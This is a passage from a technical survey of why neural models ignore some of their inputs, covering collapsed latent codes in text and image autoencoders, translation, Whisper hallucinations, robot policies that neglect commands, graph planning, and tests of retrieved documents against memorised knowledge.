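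The code didn't improve the overall fit. The model's negative ELBO was 3.58 nats per token after its prior was replaced with a second network trained to learn the encoder's average output, while the same decoder without a code scored 3.55. On CIFAR-10, both models scored 2.83 bits per dimension. Annealing failed in the same setting for every schedule length tested, as the KL collapsed when its weight approached one.

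Razavi and colleagues also restrict the encoder so that the code at each step can depend only on the present and future of the sequence. They reason that the decoder already receives the past as input, and that information about the future adds to the KL term only once but can help at many later steps. With a strong decoder, this reuse brings no net gain, because the total benefit over all tokens is limited by the information in the code, as it is for a prompt. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the KL without a committed rate fell below 10⁻⁸ bits per dimension within a few thousand training steps, with or without the restriction.

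Pelsmaeker and Aziz tested another mismatch by pairing a prior made of up to 100 bell curves with an encoder that outputs only one. Without a target rate, the code settled at about 2.5 nats. With a target of 5 nats, 32 units were active, meaning they varied with the text, compared with 13 under the usual prior. But test perplexity barely changed (81.4 against 81.5), and the accuracy gap rose only from 5.4 to 5.8 points.

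### When a model needs no floor

A floor is useful when a decoder can predict well without the code. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes an image model whose visible input leaves much more for the code to explain. The model receives part of a photograph and predicts the internal representation that another network computes for the hidden regions. If the visible part shows a pavement and a parked car, the hidden part could contain a pedestrian or a fire hydrant. A code of 128 numbers represents this uncertainty.

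During training, the encoder sees both the visible and the hidden parts, while the prior depends on the visible part alone. The loss is

squared prediction error + β · KL

with no minimum for the KL. The network predicts all the hidden regions in one pass, so it has no prefix of correct answers to rely on. The linear theory of Dang and colleagues gives a rough idea of when such a code should survive. In this notation, a code dimension stays in use if the variance that the visible part leaves unexplained is greater than β/2 along the corresponding direction. A floor is then unnecessary at the optimum, although training still has to reach it.

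The model produced varied completions for the same visible part and was more uncertain where its errors were larger. Both results suggest the code affects its predictions. Giakoumoglou and colleagues worry about the opposite failure, in which the encoder copies the hidden regions into the code and the predictor learns nothing from the visible part. The KL penalty limits this copying, and a high floor would weaken that limit.

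### Skip connections

None of the changes to the cost of the code alters how it reaches the output. Dieng, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Avoiding Latent Variable Collapse with Generative Skip Models*, feed it into every layer of the decoder. In a plain network, the first layer computes h₁ from the code z, and each later layer receives only the output of the previous one. With skip connections, each later layer computes

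hₗ₊₁ = σ(A · f(hₗ) + B · z)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function, f is the layer's ordinary computation, and A and B are matrices that the model learns. The code no longer has to survive a long chain of computations to affect the output.

Dieng and colleagues argue that adding skip connections can never lower the mutual information between the code and the output x. They use the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The proof has three steps:

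1. In the skip network, x shares at least as much information with z as with h₁, because h₁ is computed from z.
2. The information that x shares with z in the skip network is at least the information that x shares with h₁ in the plain network.
3. In the plain network, x shares at least as much information with h₁ as with z, because z affects x only through h₁.

The second step can fail because it compares two different networks, which the inequality doesn't cover. Suppose the code is a single number z and the plain network passes it on unchanged, so the mean of the output is z. If we add a skip connection with a weight of −1, the output mean becomes z − z = 0 for every code, and the mutual information falls to zero.

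A network with skip connections can behave like a plain one if its skip weights are negligible, so the highest mutual information it can reach is at least as high as the plain network's. Whether training produces higher mutual information in practice is an empirical question.

Dieng and colleagues varied the depth of an autoregressive image decoder on handwritten digits. Each additional layer lets the decoder use more distant pixels.

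| Decoder layers | KL, plain | KL, with skips | Mutual information, plain | Mutual information, with skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.31 | 13.40 | 8.56 | 8.56 |
| 3 | 10.12 | 10.71 | 7.95 | 8.20 |
| 6 | 8.82 | 9.77 | 7.53 | 7.93 |
| 9 | 7.14 | 9.34 | 6.55 | 7.80 |

The plain decoder relied less on the code as it grew stronger. Skip connections slowed this decline but didn't stop it. They also didn't harm the fit. At nine layers, the negative ELBO was 82.55 nats with skip connections and 83.06 nats without them.

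Skip connections helped much less with text. The LSTM decoder already received the code at every word, and the skip connection added it again just before the output. On Yahoo, the rate rose from 0.005 to 0.34 nats, with one active unit out of 32. A shorter path makes information in the code easier for the decoder to use, but the code still contained almost none.

Results changed when Dieng and colleagues combined skip connections with better inference, refining the encoder's output in ten steps for each text. Refinement alone gave a rate of 5.5 nats, estimated mutual information of 5.0 nats and 14 active units. Adding skip connections raised these to 15.1 nats, 7.5 nats and 32 units. The rate grew by 9.6 nats but the information by only 2.5, so most of the increase in rate seems to be mismatch with the prior. The fit also worsened, with the negative ELBO rising from 327.5 to 330.3 and perplexity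 from 59.9 to 60.9.

Some of the apparent mismatch may come from the estimate of mutual information. A code can carry at most log 10,000 ≈ 9.21 nats of information about which of 10,000 test examples it came from. In Dieng and colleagues' experiments with a simpler network on digits, the estimate was between 9.20 and 9.21 in every case, with and without skip connections. Estimates this close to the maximum can't be used to tell which code is more informative.

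### Decoders with a limited view

A decoder that sees only nearby pixels or words has to get everything else from the code. For images, Chen and colleagues replace the full prefix with a small window of earlier pixels next to the one the decoder is predicting:

p(x | z) = Π p(xᵢ | z, window around i)

Restricting the decoder's window changes the optimum itself, because the code can now provide information that the decoder cannot get elsewhere. On handwritten digits, a decoder with a small window and no code had a loss of 87.55 nats. Adding a code with a rate of 10.6 nats lowered the estimated loss to 79.48, and a more flexible prior lowered it to 78.94.

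Limiting the decoder's view doesn't have to worsen the overall fit. On another version of the digits, Chen and colleagues' model scored 79.03, slightly better than the 79.20 of an autoregressive model with the full prefix and no code. They also used free bits to keep the model from ignoring the code early in training.

In text, a short window may remove words that the decoder needs for grammar and meaning. *Learning to Drop Out* (Miladinović, Shridhar and colleagues, 2022) lists results for a limited-window text decoder that Yang and colleagues built in 2017. On Yahoo, its code had a rate of 10.0 nats, but its perplexity was 63.9, higher than the 61.6 of the plain language model that Dieng and colleagues trained on the same data.

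### Choosing which words to hide

Word dropout also limits the decoder's view, but it hides words at random and many of them matter little for what follows. Miladinović and colleagues first worked out what hiding a word does to the objective. If training hides the word before position i with probability dᵢ, the expected objective is the ordinary ELBO minus

Σᵢ dᵢ · [log p(xᵢ | all earlier words, z) − log p(xᵢ | earlier words except the last, z)]

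The bracketed term measures how much the last word helps predict the next one, given the code and the rest of the prefix. The model can reduce this penalty by getting the same information from the code or from other words in the prefix.

Suppose "Francisco" has a probability of 0.9 after "San", but only 0.01 when "San" is hidden. With dᵢ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × log 90 = 1.8 nats. If the code indicates that the text is about California and raises the probability with "San" hidden to 0.3, the penalty falls to 0.4 nats.

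Miladinović and colleagues aim dropout at informative words by training a second network, the adversary, to choose a fixed share of the words in each text to hide from the decoder. The adversary learns to lower the objective, while the autoencoder learns to raise it. A penalty keeps the adversary's choices partly random so that it doesn't keep hiding the same words. After training, the decoder sees every word.

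The table shows their results in nats per text, apart from perplexity.

| Dataset | Dropout | Rate | −ELBO | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | None | 4.2 | 328.8 | 60.3 |
| Yahoo | Random | 14.4 | 329.5 | 59.6 |
| Yahoo | Adversarial | 14.4 | 328.4 | 59.1 |
| Yelp | None | 2.3 | 356.4 | 40.1 |
| Yelp | Random | 5.9 | 354.2 | 38.5 |
| Yelp | Adversarial | 6.5 | 354.2 | 38.2 |

The decoder uses the code even when given the whole prefix. On Yahoo, adversarial dropout raised the rate by 10.2 nats and slightly improved the negative ELBO, so the code must have improved reconstruction by more than 10 nats. Most of the rise in the rate comes from hiding words rather than from how they are chosen, since random dropout reached the same rate. Adversarial dropout fit Yahoo slightly better than random dropout, possibly in part because its best setting hid 30 percent of the words and the best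 random setting hid 40 percent. The advantage was larger on short image captions, where the rate rose from 6.0 to 8.0 nats and the negative ELBO fell from 33.8 to 32.7.

These results contrast with the near-zero rates that Pelsmaeker and Aziz got from word dropout. Miladinović and colleagues combined dropout with KL annealing and a decoder containing an additional LSTM that read the code but not the words. Even without dropout, this model kept some information in its code on Yahoo and Yelp, so dropout didn't have to prevent collapse by itself. Their mutual information estimate for Yahoo, 13.6 nats, should also be read cautiously because it exceeds the 9.2 nats needed to identify one of the 10,000 test texts.

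### What the codes contain

Limiting the decoder's window lets the designer partly choose what the code stores. Chen and colleagues compared windows of 4 by 2, 5 by 3 and 7 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10. The code kept detailed shapes with the smallest window and only rough ones with the largest. The codes often lost some of the colour, probably because neighbouring pixels already reveal it. When they gave the decoder only a greyscale version of its window, the code kept more colour and the rebuilt objects were easier to recognise.

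The same method can also discard important information. On Omniglot, where small strokes distinguish one character from another, the reconstructed image sometimes showed a different character. Chen and colleagues conclude that the designer has to decide which information is important and restrict the decoder accordingly.

Researchers also test whether a simple classifier can use the code for a task the model was not trained on. A classifier identified handwritten digits with 98.1 percent accuracy using the code from a model with skip connections, compared with 97.2 percent for the plain model. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier identified the object 68 percent of the time using Razavi and colleagues' most informative code, which held 92 bits per image. Higher rates generally improved classification, but a better likelihood did not reliably do so.

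For text, these papers give less evidence that the code describes meaning. Pelsmaeker and Aziz encoded two sentences and decoded points between the two codes. In one series, which ran from a sentence about lawyers planning an appeal to one about a damaged market, the first two sentences in between began "Lawyers for the" and the other four began with "This". Pelsmaeker and Aziz see a smooth change of topic and grammar in such series, but the same pattern could appear if the code stored little more than the opening words and the decoder continued from them.

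The numbers are also consistent with this interpretation. A code of 5 nats can select one of about 148 equally likely openings. An accuracy gap of 6.2 points over a 22-word sentence amounts to about 1.4 more correct words, which could all be at the start. The first word is an obvious candidate for storage because the decoder has no prefix to predict it from. A swap test could separate the two explanations. It would keep the opening words fixed, replace the code with one from a sentence that has the same opening but a different topic, and measure whether the predictions for later words change.

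## Ignored inputs in translation, speech, vision and robot control

A translation model can receive both a latent code and an input that carries no KL penalty, so the two can be compared directly. Pagnoni, Liu and Li (2018), in *Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Neural Machine Translation*, gave an LSTM decoder a German sentence to translate into English, along with a latent code. They annealed the KL term and fed the code into the decoder at every word, but the KL still fell to 0.0092 nats per word. The decoder evidently used the German sentence, since its translations scored 31.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 30.2 for an ordinary translation model. Fixing the KL weight at 0.25 raised the KL to 0.45 nats per word, but it also raised the total loss from 2.04 to 2.23 nats per word.

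The coding argument predicts this contrast. But systems that translate, transcribe speech, answer questions about pictures or control robots sometimes also ignore inputs they could use without penalty.

### Source and prefix in translation

Translation models occasionally produce fluent sentences that have little to do with the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, examined the usual explanation, that the prefix has too much influence. Their method traces the model's score for its most likely next word backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it while keeping the total constant. This gives every source word and prefix word a share, and the shares add up to one.

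In English-to-French models, the source's share of influence on each predicted word fell as the translation went on. This does not by itself show that the models ignored the source, because the source has the whole share at the first word, when there is no prefix, and each word added to the prefix then reduces it.

A stronger test replaced the prefix with words from an unrelated French sentence. The source's share dropped at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was a single word. Redundancy can't explain the drop, because a misleading prefix makes the source more useful. Ordinary training uses only correct prefixes, so the model was never trained on misleading ones.

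Voita and colleagues also changed how reliable each input was during training. The source's share rose when they replaced 10 percent of the French words in the prefix with random words, and it fell in the test with unrelated prefixes when they did the same to the source. Both results fit the information argument, since noise in the prefix leaves more to be predicted from the source. However, the experiments measured shares, not translation errors.

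Minimum risk training kept the source's share highest when the prefix was unrelated. This method samples several candidate translations from the model and trains it to reduce their expected error, so the model also learns from prefixes it generated. Voita and colleagues cite earlier work in which the method reduced hallucinations.

Unlike a collapsed code, the source also regained its share during training after an initial fall. A source sentence remains just as informative while the decoder neglects it.

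### Invented speech

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, writes transcripts with an autoregressive decoder. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Thirty-eight percent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

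Recordings without speech give a cleaner test because the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3 percent of such recordings, often stock phrases from subtitles. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9 percent for the same model on their own test set, so the rate depends heavily on the recordings.

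Redundancy is a poor explanation for why Whisper invents text when nobody is speaking. The decoder has no earlier words from which to predict the first invented one, and the audio is enough to show that there is no speech. Aparin and colleagues found that the audio encoder's activations contain information about whether Whisper will invent text. They cut the rate of invented text to 27.3 percent by shifting these activations in a chosen direction, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The decoder therefore responds to the encoder, but without this shift, the signal for silence is often too weak to produce an empty transcript.

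*Calm-Whisper* (2025), which targets particular attention heads, reports a reduction of more than 80 percent in invented text with no loss of accuracy on speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the most common invented phrases so that a program can delete them. Deleting them cleans up the transcript but doesn't change how the decoder uses the audio.

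Newer systems have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR on recordings of noise, and each wrote text for 25.2 percent of the files. The paper's own model, which learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is, did so for 4.5 percent.

### Pictures and prior knowledge

A model can often answer a question about a picture without using the picture. For example, it can answer "yellow" when asked the color of a banana, because most bananas are yellow. In early datasets for visual question answering, many kinds of question had one very common answer. The second version of the VQA benchmark, from 2017, therefore pairs a question with two similar pictures that need different answers. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question must get at least one of each pair wrong.

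In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested six recent vision-language models on photographs with altered colours, such as a purple banana. They asked for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" inside a box. The models named the colour in the picture 64 to 79 percent of the time, and using the word "banana" lowered the probability of that answer by only 0.04 to 0.09. In five of the six models, the word had relatively more influence as the researchers drained the colour from the photograph. Relying more on the word is reasonable when the picture is unclear, and it doesn't show that the models neglected the picture.

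Text that stated an answer had a stronger effect. In another test, the picture included a ruler for measuring a quantity, and a sentence gave a range for that quantity. Between 39 and 78 percent of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. An average can hide this behaviour, because a model that copies the text 70 percent of the time and otherwise reads the picture gives the picture the same average weight, 0.3, as a model that blends the two in that proportion every time. Xie and Alanwar tested models that were already trained, so their results don't show whether redundant training data caused the copying.

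### Copied actions and ignored commands in robots

The networks that control robots, called policies, often learn by imitating recorded behaviour. A driving policy may receive its previous action along with the camera image. Suppose the data contain ten actions per second and the driver changes action once every ten seconds. Repeating the previous action is then right 99 percent of the time, and the policy needs the image only to predict the changes. When the policy drives the car, it may stop at a red light and stay there after the light turns green. The previous action has the same role as the prefix in a language model. Removing the previous action from the input may not be enough, because a policy that sees several images in a row can infer the car's speed from them.

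Vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a command, can similarly ignore the command. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes one that still fetched the salad dressing when the command was a meaningless string of letters.

The way people collect robot data makes such neglect easy. They often record one task many times in the same scene, so the scene reveals the command. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) adds that a single command usually accompanies a long sequence of images. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give an upper limit on what the command can add:

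I(command; action | image) ≤ H(command | image)

If a scene appears equally often with ten different commands, the command can add at most 3.3 bits of information to what the scene already provides. The command adds nothing if the scene always appears with the same one.

Lian and colleagues trained one policy with commands and another without them on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives success rates in percent.

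| Group of tasks | Trained with commands | Trained without commands |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the Goal group, all ten tasks share the same scene, so only the command identifies the right one. In the other groups, the scene nearly always identifies the task. Most of the commands are therefore redundant, but a policy trained with them may still use them. Testing whether it does requires giving it a command that conflicts with the scene's usual task.

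Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, by keeping the scene fixed and replacing the command with one for another task that was possible in it. In the Goal group, the model carried out the new command in 97 percent of trials. In the Object group, it did so in at most 1 percent and carried out the scene's usual task in at least 97 percent. A single model trained on all the groups scored 98 percent on Goal and 0 percent on Object, so a general inability to follow commands can't explain the difference.

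Another model, π0.5, also followed 97 percent of the substituted commands in the Goal group. In the Object group, it followed 28 percent, carried out the usual task in 30 percent of trials and completed neither in the remaining 42 percent. Redundancy therefore affected the two models differently.

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the neglect of commands posterior collapse and cites the early work on text autoencoders. Like those autoencoders, a robot model can ignore its input without raising its training loss, if the scene determines the command. Using the command doesn't raise the loss either, so the objective favors neither behavior, which may be why different models behave differently.

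### Changing the robots' training data

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of redundancy by changing the training data. They fine-tuned a model called π0 on a real robot arm, using one camera viewpoint for one object and its command, and another viewpoint for a second object and command. The model learned to choose its action from the viewpoint. With the pairings reversed, it succeeded in 20 percent of trials. People scored its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6, on a scale where 0 means none.

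They then added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints. Success with the reversed pairings rose to 75 percent and the shortcut score fell to 0. If each viewpoint has equal numbers of recordings for its two objects, the uncertainty about the command when the viewpoint is known rises from zero to one bit. The new recordings also added data, but a simulated experiment suggests that quantity or variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but kept each task's viewpoints separate, success on new pairings fell to zero.

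Glossop and colleagues created conflicting examples automatically. They used a vision-language model to generate other commands that the robot could have followed at points in existing recordings, and a simpler policy to generate the matching movements. Training on these examples roughly doubled success on manipulation tasks with distracting objects, but made little difference without them, when the task was already clear from the scene. Reviewers judged only about 70 percent of the new labels correct, so the method doesn't seem to need very accurate labels.

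Xie and Alanwar tried the reverse, making a useful command redundant. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every image. Each task had its own colour, so the model could identify every task from the square alone. Yet when the command and the square disagreed, the model followed the command in 92 percent of trials, compared with 93 percent for a model trained without squares. When the command was unreadable, it carried out the task indicated by the square in only 7 to 8 percent of trials.

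The pretrained model could already use commands, so it fitted the data without learning what the squares meant. The command and the square were redundant, so the model could ignore either one, and its earlier training seems to have determined which. Fine-tuning lasted only about 15,000 steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so longer training might give a different result.

### What a neglected command still does

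*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows with π0 that removing a command and replacing it can lead to different conclusions. Without a command, π0's success on the Object tasks fell from 98.8 to 26.8 percent, so the model clearly depended on having one. But when the researchers asked for different objects, π0 never completed the new task, and it completed the original one in 45 percent of trials. The model may have used the familiar command as a trigger for a learned routine, not as a description of the task.

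Estimates also vary between papers. Fang and colleagues, Xie and Alanwar, and Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*) report success rates ranging from 22 to 72 percent for π0.5 on the Object tasks when the command is empty or unreadable.

Grant and colleagues examined five vision-language-action models and could read the command from the internal activity of all five. Four of the models gave the command less weight than the image whenever the scene revealed the goal. When Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the scene's usual task, average success on the new commands rose from 20 to 40 percent across three models, which suggests that the scene often outweighs a command the model can follow.

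Other remedies change the training objective or the order of training. Lian and colleagues reward the model for actions that reveal more about the command than the image does. This raised success from 55.2 to 66.5 percent in SimplerEnv, a simulated test that differs visually from the training data. The reward cannot help if the image fully determines the command, so the method still needs some variety in the data. *LA4VLA* (2026) first trains on commands and movements without images, so that the model learns to use the command before it can rely on the scene instead. Fang and colleagues instead amplify the command's effect when the robot acts.

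### Planning a path from the destination

In the graph-path task, each prompt lists the connections of a star-shaped graph in random order, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a destination at the end of one arm. As with the rail itineraries, the model needs the destination only for the first step. With five arms, the destination provides 2.3 bits about that step.

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 of these graphs. On new graphs with two, five and ten arms, the models found the right path about 50, 20 and 10 percent of the time, which is no better than picking an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time. The models had learned to use the prefix to continue a path, but not to use the destination to choose one.

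Hiding the prefix during training helped GPT-2 Large. When Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced all the correct earlier steps with a dummy token, the model solved 99.0 percent of five-arm graphs and 97.8 percent of ten-arm graphs. It still failed with twenty arms or much longer paths. Writing the path backwards worked better, because only one connection leads back from each point towards the centre.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the shortcut through the prefix is not the whole cause. In these experiments, the model did not learn the ordinary task even on graphs with nine points and a constant supply of new examples. Hiding only some of the earlier steps, as in word dropout, made small graphs learnable. So did listing each arm's connections in order, although this left the shortcut in place. Frydenlund concludes that the model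 needs training examples that teach parts of the backward search, and that the ordinary task provides too few.

Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) found in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* that autoregressive models could still learn the original task when they also had to predict the description of the graph. But as the graph got larger, the number of examples they needed grew much faster than it did for diffusion models, which can fill in the path backwards from the destination. When both kinds of model had to write the path backwards, they needed similar amounts of data.

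Training models to predict further ahead also helps. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that small networks learn to work back from the destination when they predict two tokens at a time. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state, and the model solved graphs of every size tested.

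### Redundancy and model strength compared

The evidence that redundancy causes neglect is strongest for robot commands, because Xing and colleagues changed which inputs predicted the task and the neglect changed too. In translation, adding noise to the prefix changed the source's share of influence as expected. For copied actions and answers about pictures, redundancy as a cause is only inferred from patterns in the data. In the graph task, redundancy affects the later steps and may deprive the model of practice on the first step, but the model still needs the destination to choose that first step.

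Stronger models don't always rely less on their inputs. Voita and colleagues trained the same translation network on 1 to 30 million sentence pairs and found that more data generally raised the source sentence's share of influence on the predictions. Glossop and colleagues trained two policies on the same augmented robot data, and the one with a pretrained vision-language model followed commands better than the one with a smaller network. A strong model can be better both at understanding the input and at predicting without it.

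The evidence from speech is mixed. Whisper large-v3 invented text for 86.9 percent of Aparin and colleagues' recordings without speech, compared with 72.6 percent for Whisper small. *Calm-Whisper* notes that Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on Whisper's transcripts, invents less text on long recordings. Neither comparison isolates the effect of decoder strength, because the models differ in other ways too.

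In the graph task, GPT-2 Large did no better than a much smaller network under ordinary teacher forcing; both guessed the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the prefix, GPT-2 Large learned the five-arm and ten-arm graphs, while the small network learned only the simplest two-arm graph.

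## Tests of retrieved context against memorised knowledge

When a retrieved document agrees with what a language model remembers, the answer can't show whether the model used the document. Researchers therefore create knowledge conflicts, in which the document and the model's memory give different answers. The standard test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a document and record its answer.
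2. Supply a document that gives a different answer, and ask again.
3. Count how often the model gives the document's answer, its earlier answer, or neither.

### Made-up and real documents

Whether a model follows a document or its memorised answer depends heavily on how researchers make the document. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took real passages and replaced the correct name with another. One altered passage says that Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, guards the gates of heaven, although the rest of the text still describes Saint Peter. Xie and colleagues later had a language model write fluent passages supporting a false answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the two results. Models kept their memorised answer about 47 percent of the time with the altered passages, but adopted the document's answer about 96 percent of the time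 with the generated ones.

In both designs the document is wrong and the model's memory is right. But people usually add documents to correct or update what a model remembers. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, therefore kept only questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, and gave it a real document with the right answer. For example, when a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, they gave it a biographical passage with the correct answer, cholera. Keeping the remembered answer is always an error in this design, whereas it may be the better choice when the document is false.

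### Context reliance during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on requests paired with good responses. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that this tuning first makes a model rely more on documents in its prompt, then less. The decline is unexpected because many of the training requests include a document. They tuned Llama 2 7B on TULU, a general collection of instructions, and tested it repeatedly along the way. When the document contradicted what the model had memorised, the share of answers that followed the document rose from 30 to 60 percent, then fell to about 35 percent, while scores on standard tests of mathematics, reasoning and reading kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared in three model families and with three tuning datasets.

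The tests used altered biographies of 500 real people, invented world events, and famous quotations that the model had to finish differently, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The model's reliance on the context often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the training data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause of the later decline.

Goyal and colleagues then changed the data to test other explanations for the fall in reliance on context. To check whether tuning had taught the model new facts that competed with the documents, they removed the 5 percent of examples that named countries or capitals. Reliance on context, measured with a test about capital cities, still fell. To check whether too few training examples included a context, they kept only the examples that did, about 30 percent of the dataset, and reliance still fell. It even fell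 during training on SQuAD, a reading dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

To remove examples that didn't need their context, Goyal and colleagues measured how well the model could predict each response without it, and dropped the quarter that it predicted best. When they trained on the rest, the model's reliance on context barely fell. Having less data can't explain this, because the context-only subset was also much smaller than the full dataset.

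In some examples, the context is redundant because the model already remembers the answer, such as which country Lionel Messi plays for. In others, the answer's prefix makes the context redundant. Suppose the context names a country and the model is asked for its five top goalscorers. The first name largely reveals the country, and teacher forcing gives the model that name while it learns to predict the other four.

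Redundant examples do more harm here than in the earlier example, where the passage agreed with memory 95 percent of the time and using it therefore lowered the loss only slightly. Early in tuning, the examples that need their context have the highest loss, so they dominate the gradient and increase attention to the context. Once the model predicts those examples well, the redundant ones dominate the gradient. Memory initially predicts their answers better than the context does, so the model can lower its loss by shifting attention from the context to the subject of the question.

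Goyal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, if training adjusts only where the head attends. With a suitable learning rate, the first training step raises attention to the context and the second lowers it. The filtering experiment is better evidence for large models, because removing redundant examples from real training data nearly eliminated the decline.

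Adding examples that contradict the model's memory was less effective. It improved reliance on the altered biographies, which resembled the added examples, but not on the quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD, whose passages are true, fell from 76 to 62 percent when the added examples amounted to a tenth of the original dataset.

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models tuned with context attended to it more and relied less on memory. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with more context made Qwen3 models more accurate when the test supplied a supporting document, but generally less accurate when it supplied no document or a misleading one.

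### Finding a sentence in a long text

A conflict test can't show whether a tuned model has become worse at retrieving information from its context or only less likely to use it when it contradicts memorised knowledge. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a test with no deliberate conflict, in which the model had to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Most of the eight open models they tested, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters, missed more of the sentence's keywords after instruction tuning than before.

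The tuned models still had the ability to find the sentence. They made fewer errors when Yihan Wang and colleagues removed the chat template, the markers that label text as coming from the user or the assistant. With the template in place, all the models paid less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's. When the researchers forced Llama 2 13B Chat to attend more to the user's text, its recall rose from 92.1 to 93.8 percent, which closed a little under half of the gap to the 95.8 percent it reached without the template.

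Yihan Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn this bias from training examples they can answer without the user's text. They scored each training response by how strongly a tuned model attended to the user's text while producing it. At their threshold, only 10 to 23 percent of instructions in three popular datasets counted as context-dependent.

Their remedy keeps all the examples but adds a special token to the instructions that depend on context. The model can then learn to attend closely to the user's text when the token is present, and users can add the token to a query when the context matters. With Llama 2 7B and conversations from ShareGPT, the token raised recall of the hidden sentence from 34 to 70 percent. Accuracy on SQuAD improved in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but by at most 2.9 points.

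The effect on general ability was mixed. The same Llama 2 model's rating for overall response quality fell from 6.5 to 5.7 with one training dataset but rose from 5.8 to 6.2 with another. The researchers warn that the model may also learn other features of the marked examples through the token, especially when there are few such examples.

### Short false claims and full passages

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models. They presented each false claim either as a single sentence, such as one stating that Messi plays basketball, or as a passage with supporting details about his supposed NBA career. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model followed the false claim.

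| Model | Sentence, base | Sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

To see what tuning had changed inside the networks, Pandere and colleagues identified the attention heads that most influenced the choice between context and memory. The base and tuned versions largely used the same heads. In the base models, switching off the five heads that most favoured the context made them follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while switching off random heads in the later layers changed almost nothing. Tuning seems to have kept the mechanism for using context but shifted the balance towards memory.

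The tuned models rejected unsupported falsehoods, which Pandere and colleagues see as sound scepticism, but they accepted the same falsehoods 88 to 99 percent of the time when they came with invented details. They had become more sensitive to how a claim was presented, but not necessarily better at judging whether it was true. A fairer test would include short statements that are true, such as news that a company has moved its headquarters, because a model that rejected those as often as the false ones would be discounting statements for being short.

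Tuning also makes some models answer from memory more often and others less often. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models short false statements about capitals, athletes, companies and other subjects. Averaged equally over six subjects, tuning raised the rate of remembered answers by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral 3 but lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3. One possible reason, suggested by the results of Goyal and colleagues, is that a model's final reliance on context depends on when tuning stops and how many redundant examples it includes.

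### Documents, earlier answers and instructions

Jeripity Venkata argues that conflict studies disagree partly because they test models in three different situations. The model may see only a document and a question, it may already have given its own answer, or the task may specify which source to use. Jeripity Venkata compared these situations by asking five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and supplying a one-sentence false answer to each. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the false sentence. The last column covers 100 of the questions.

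| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
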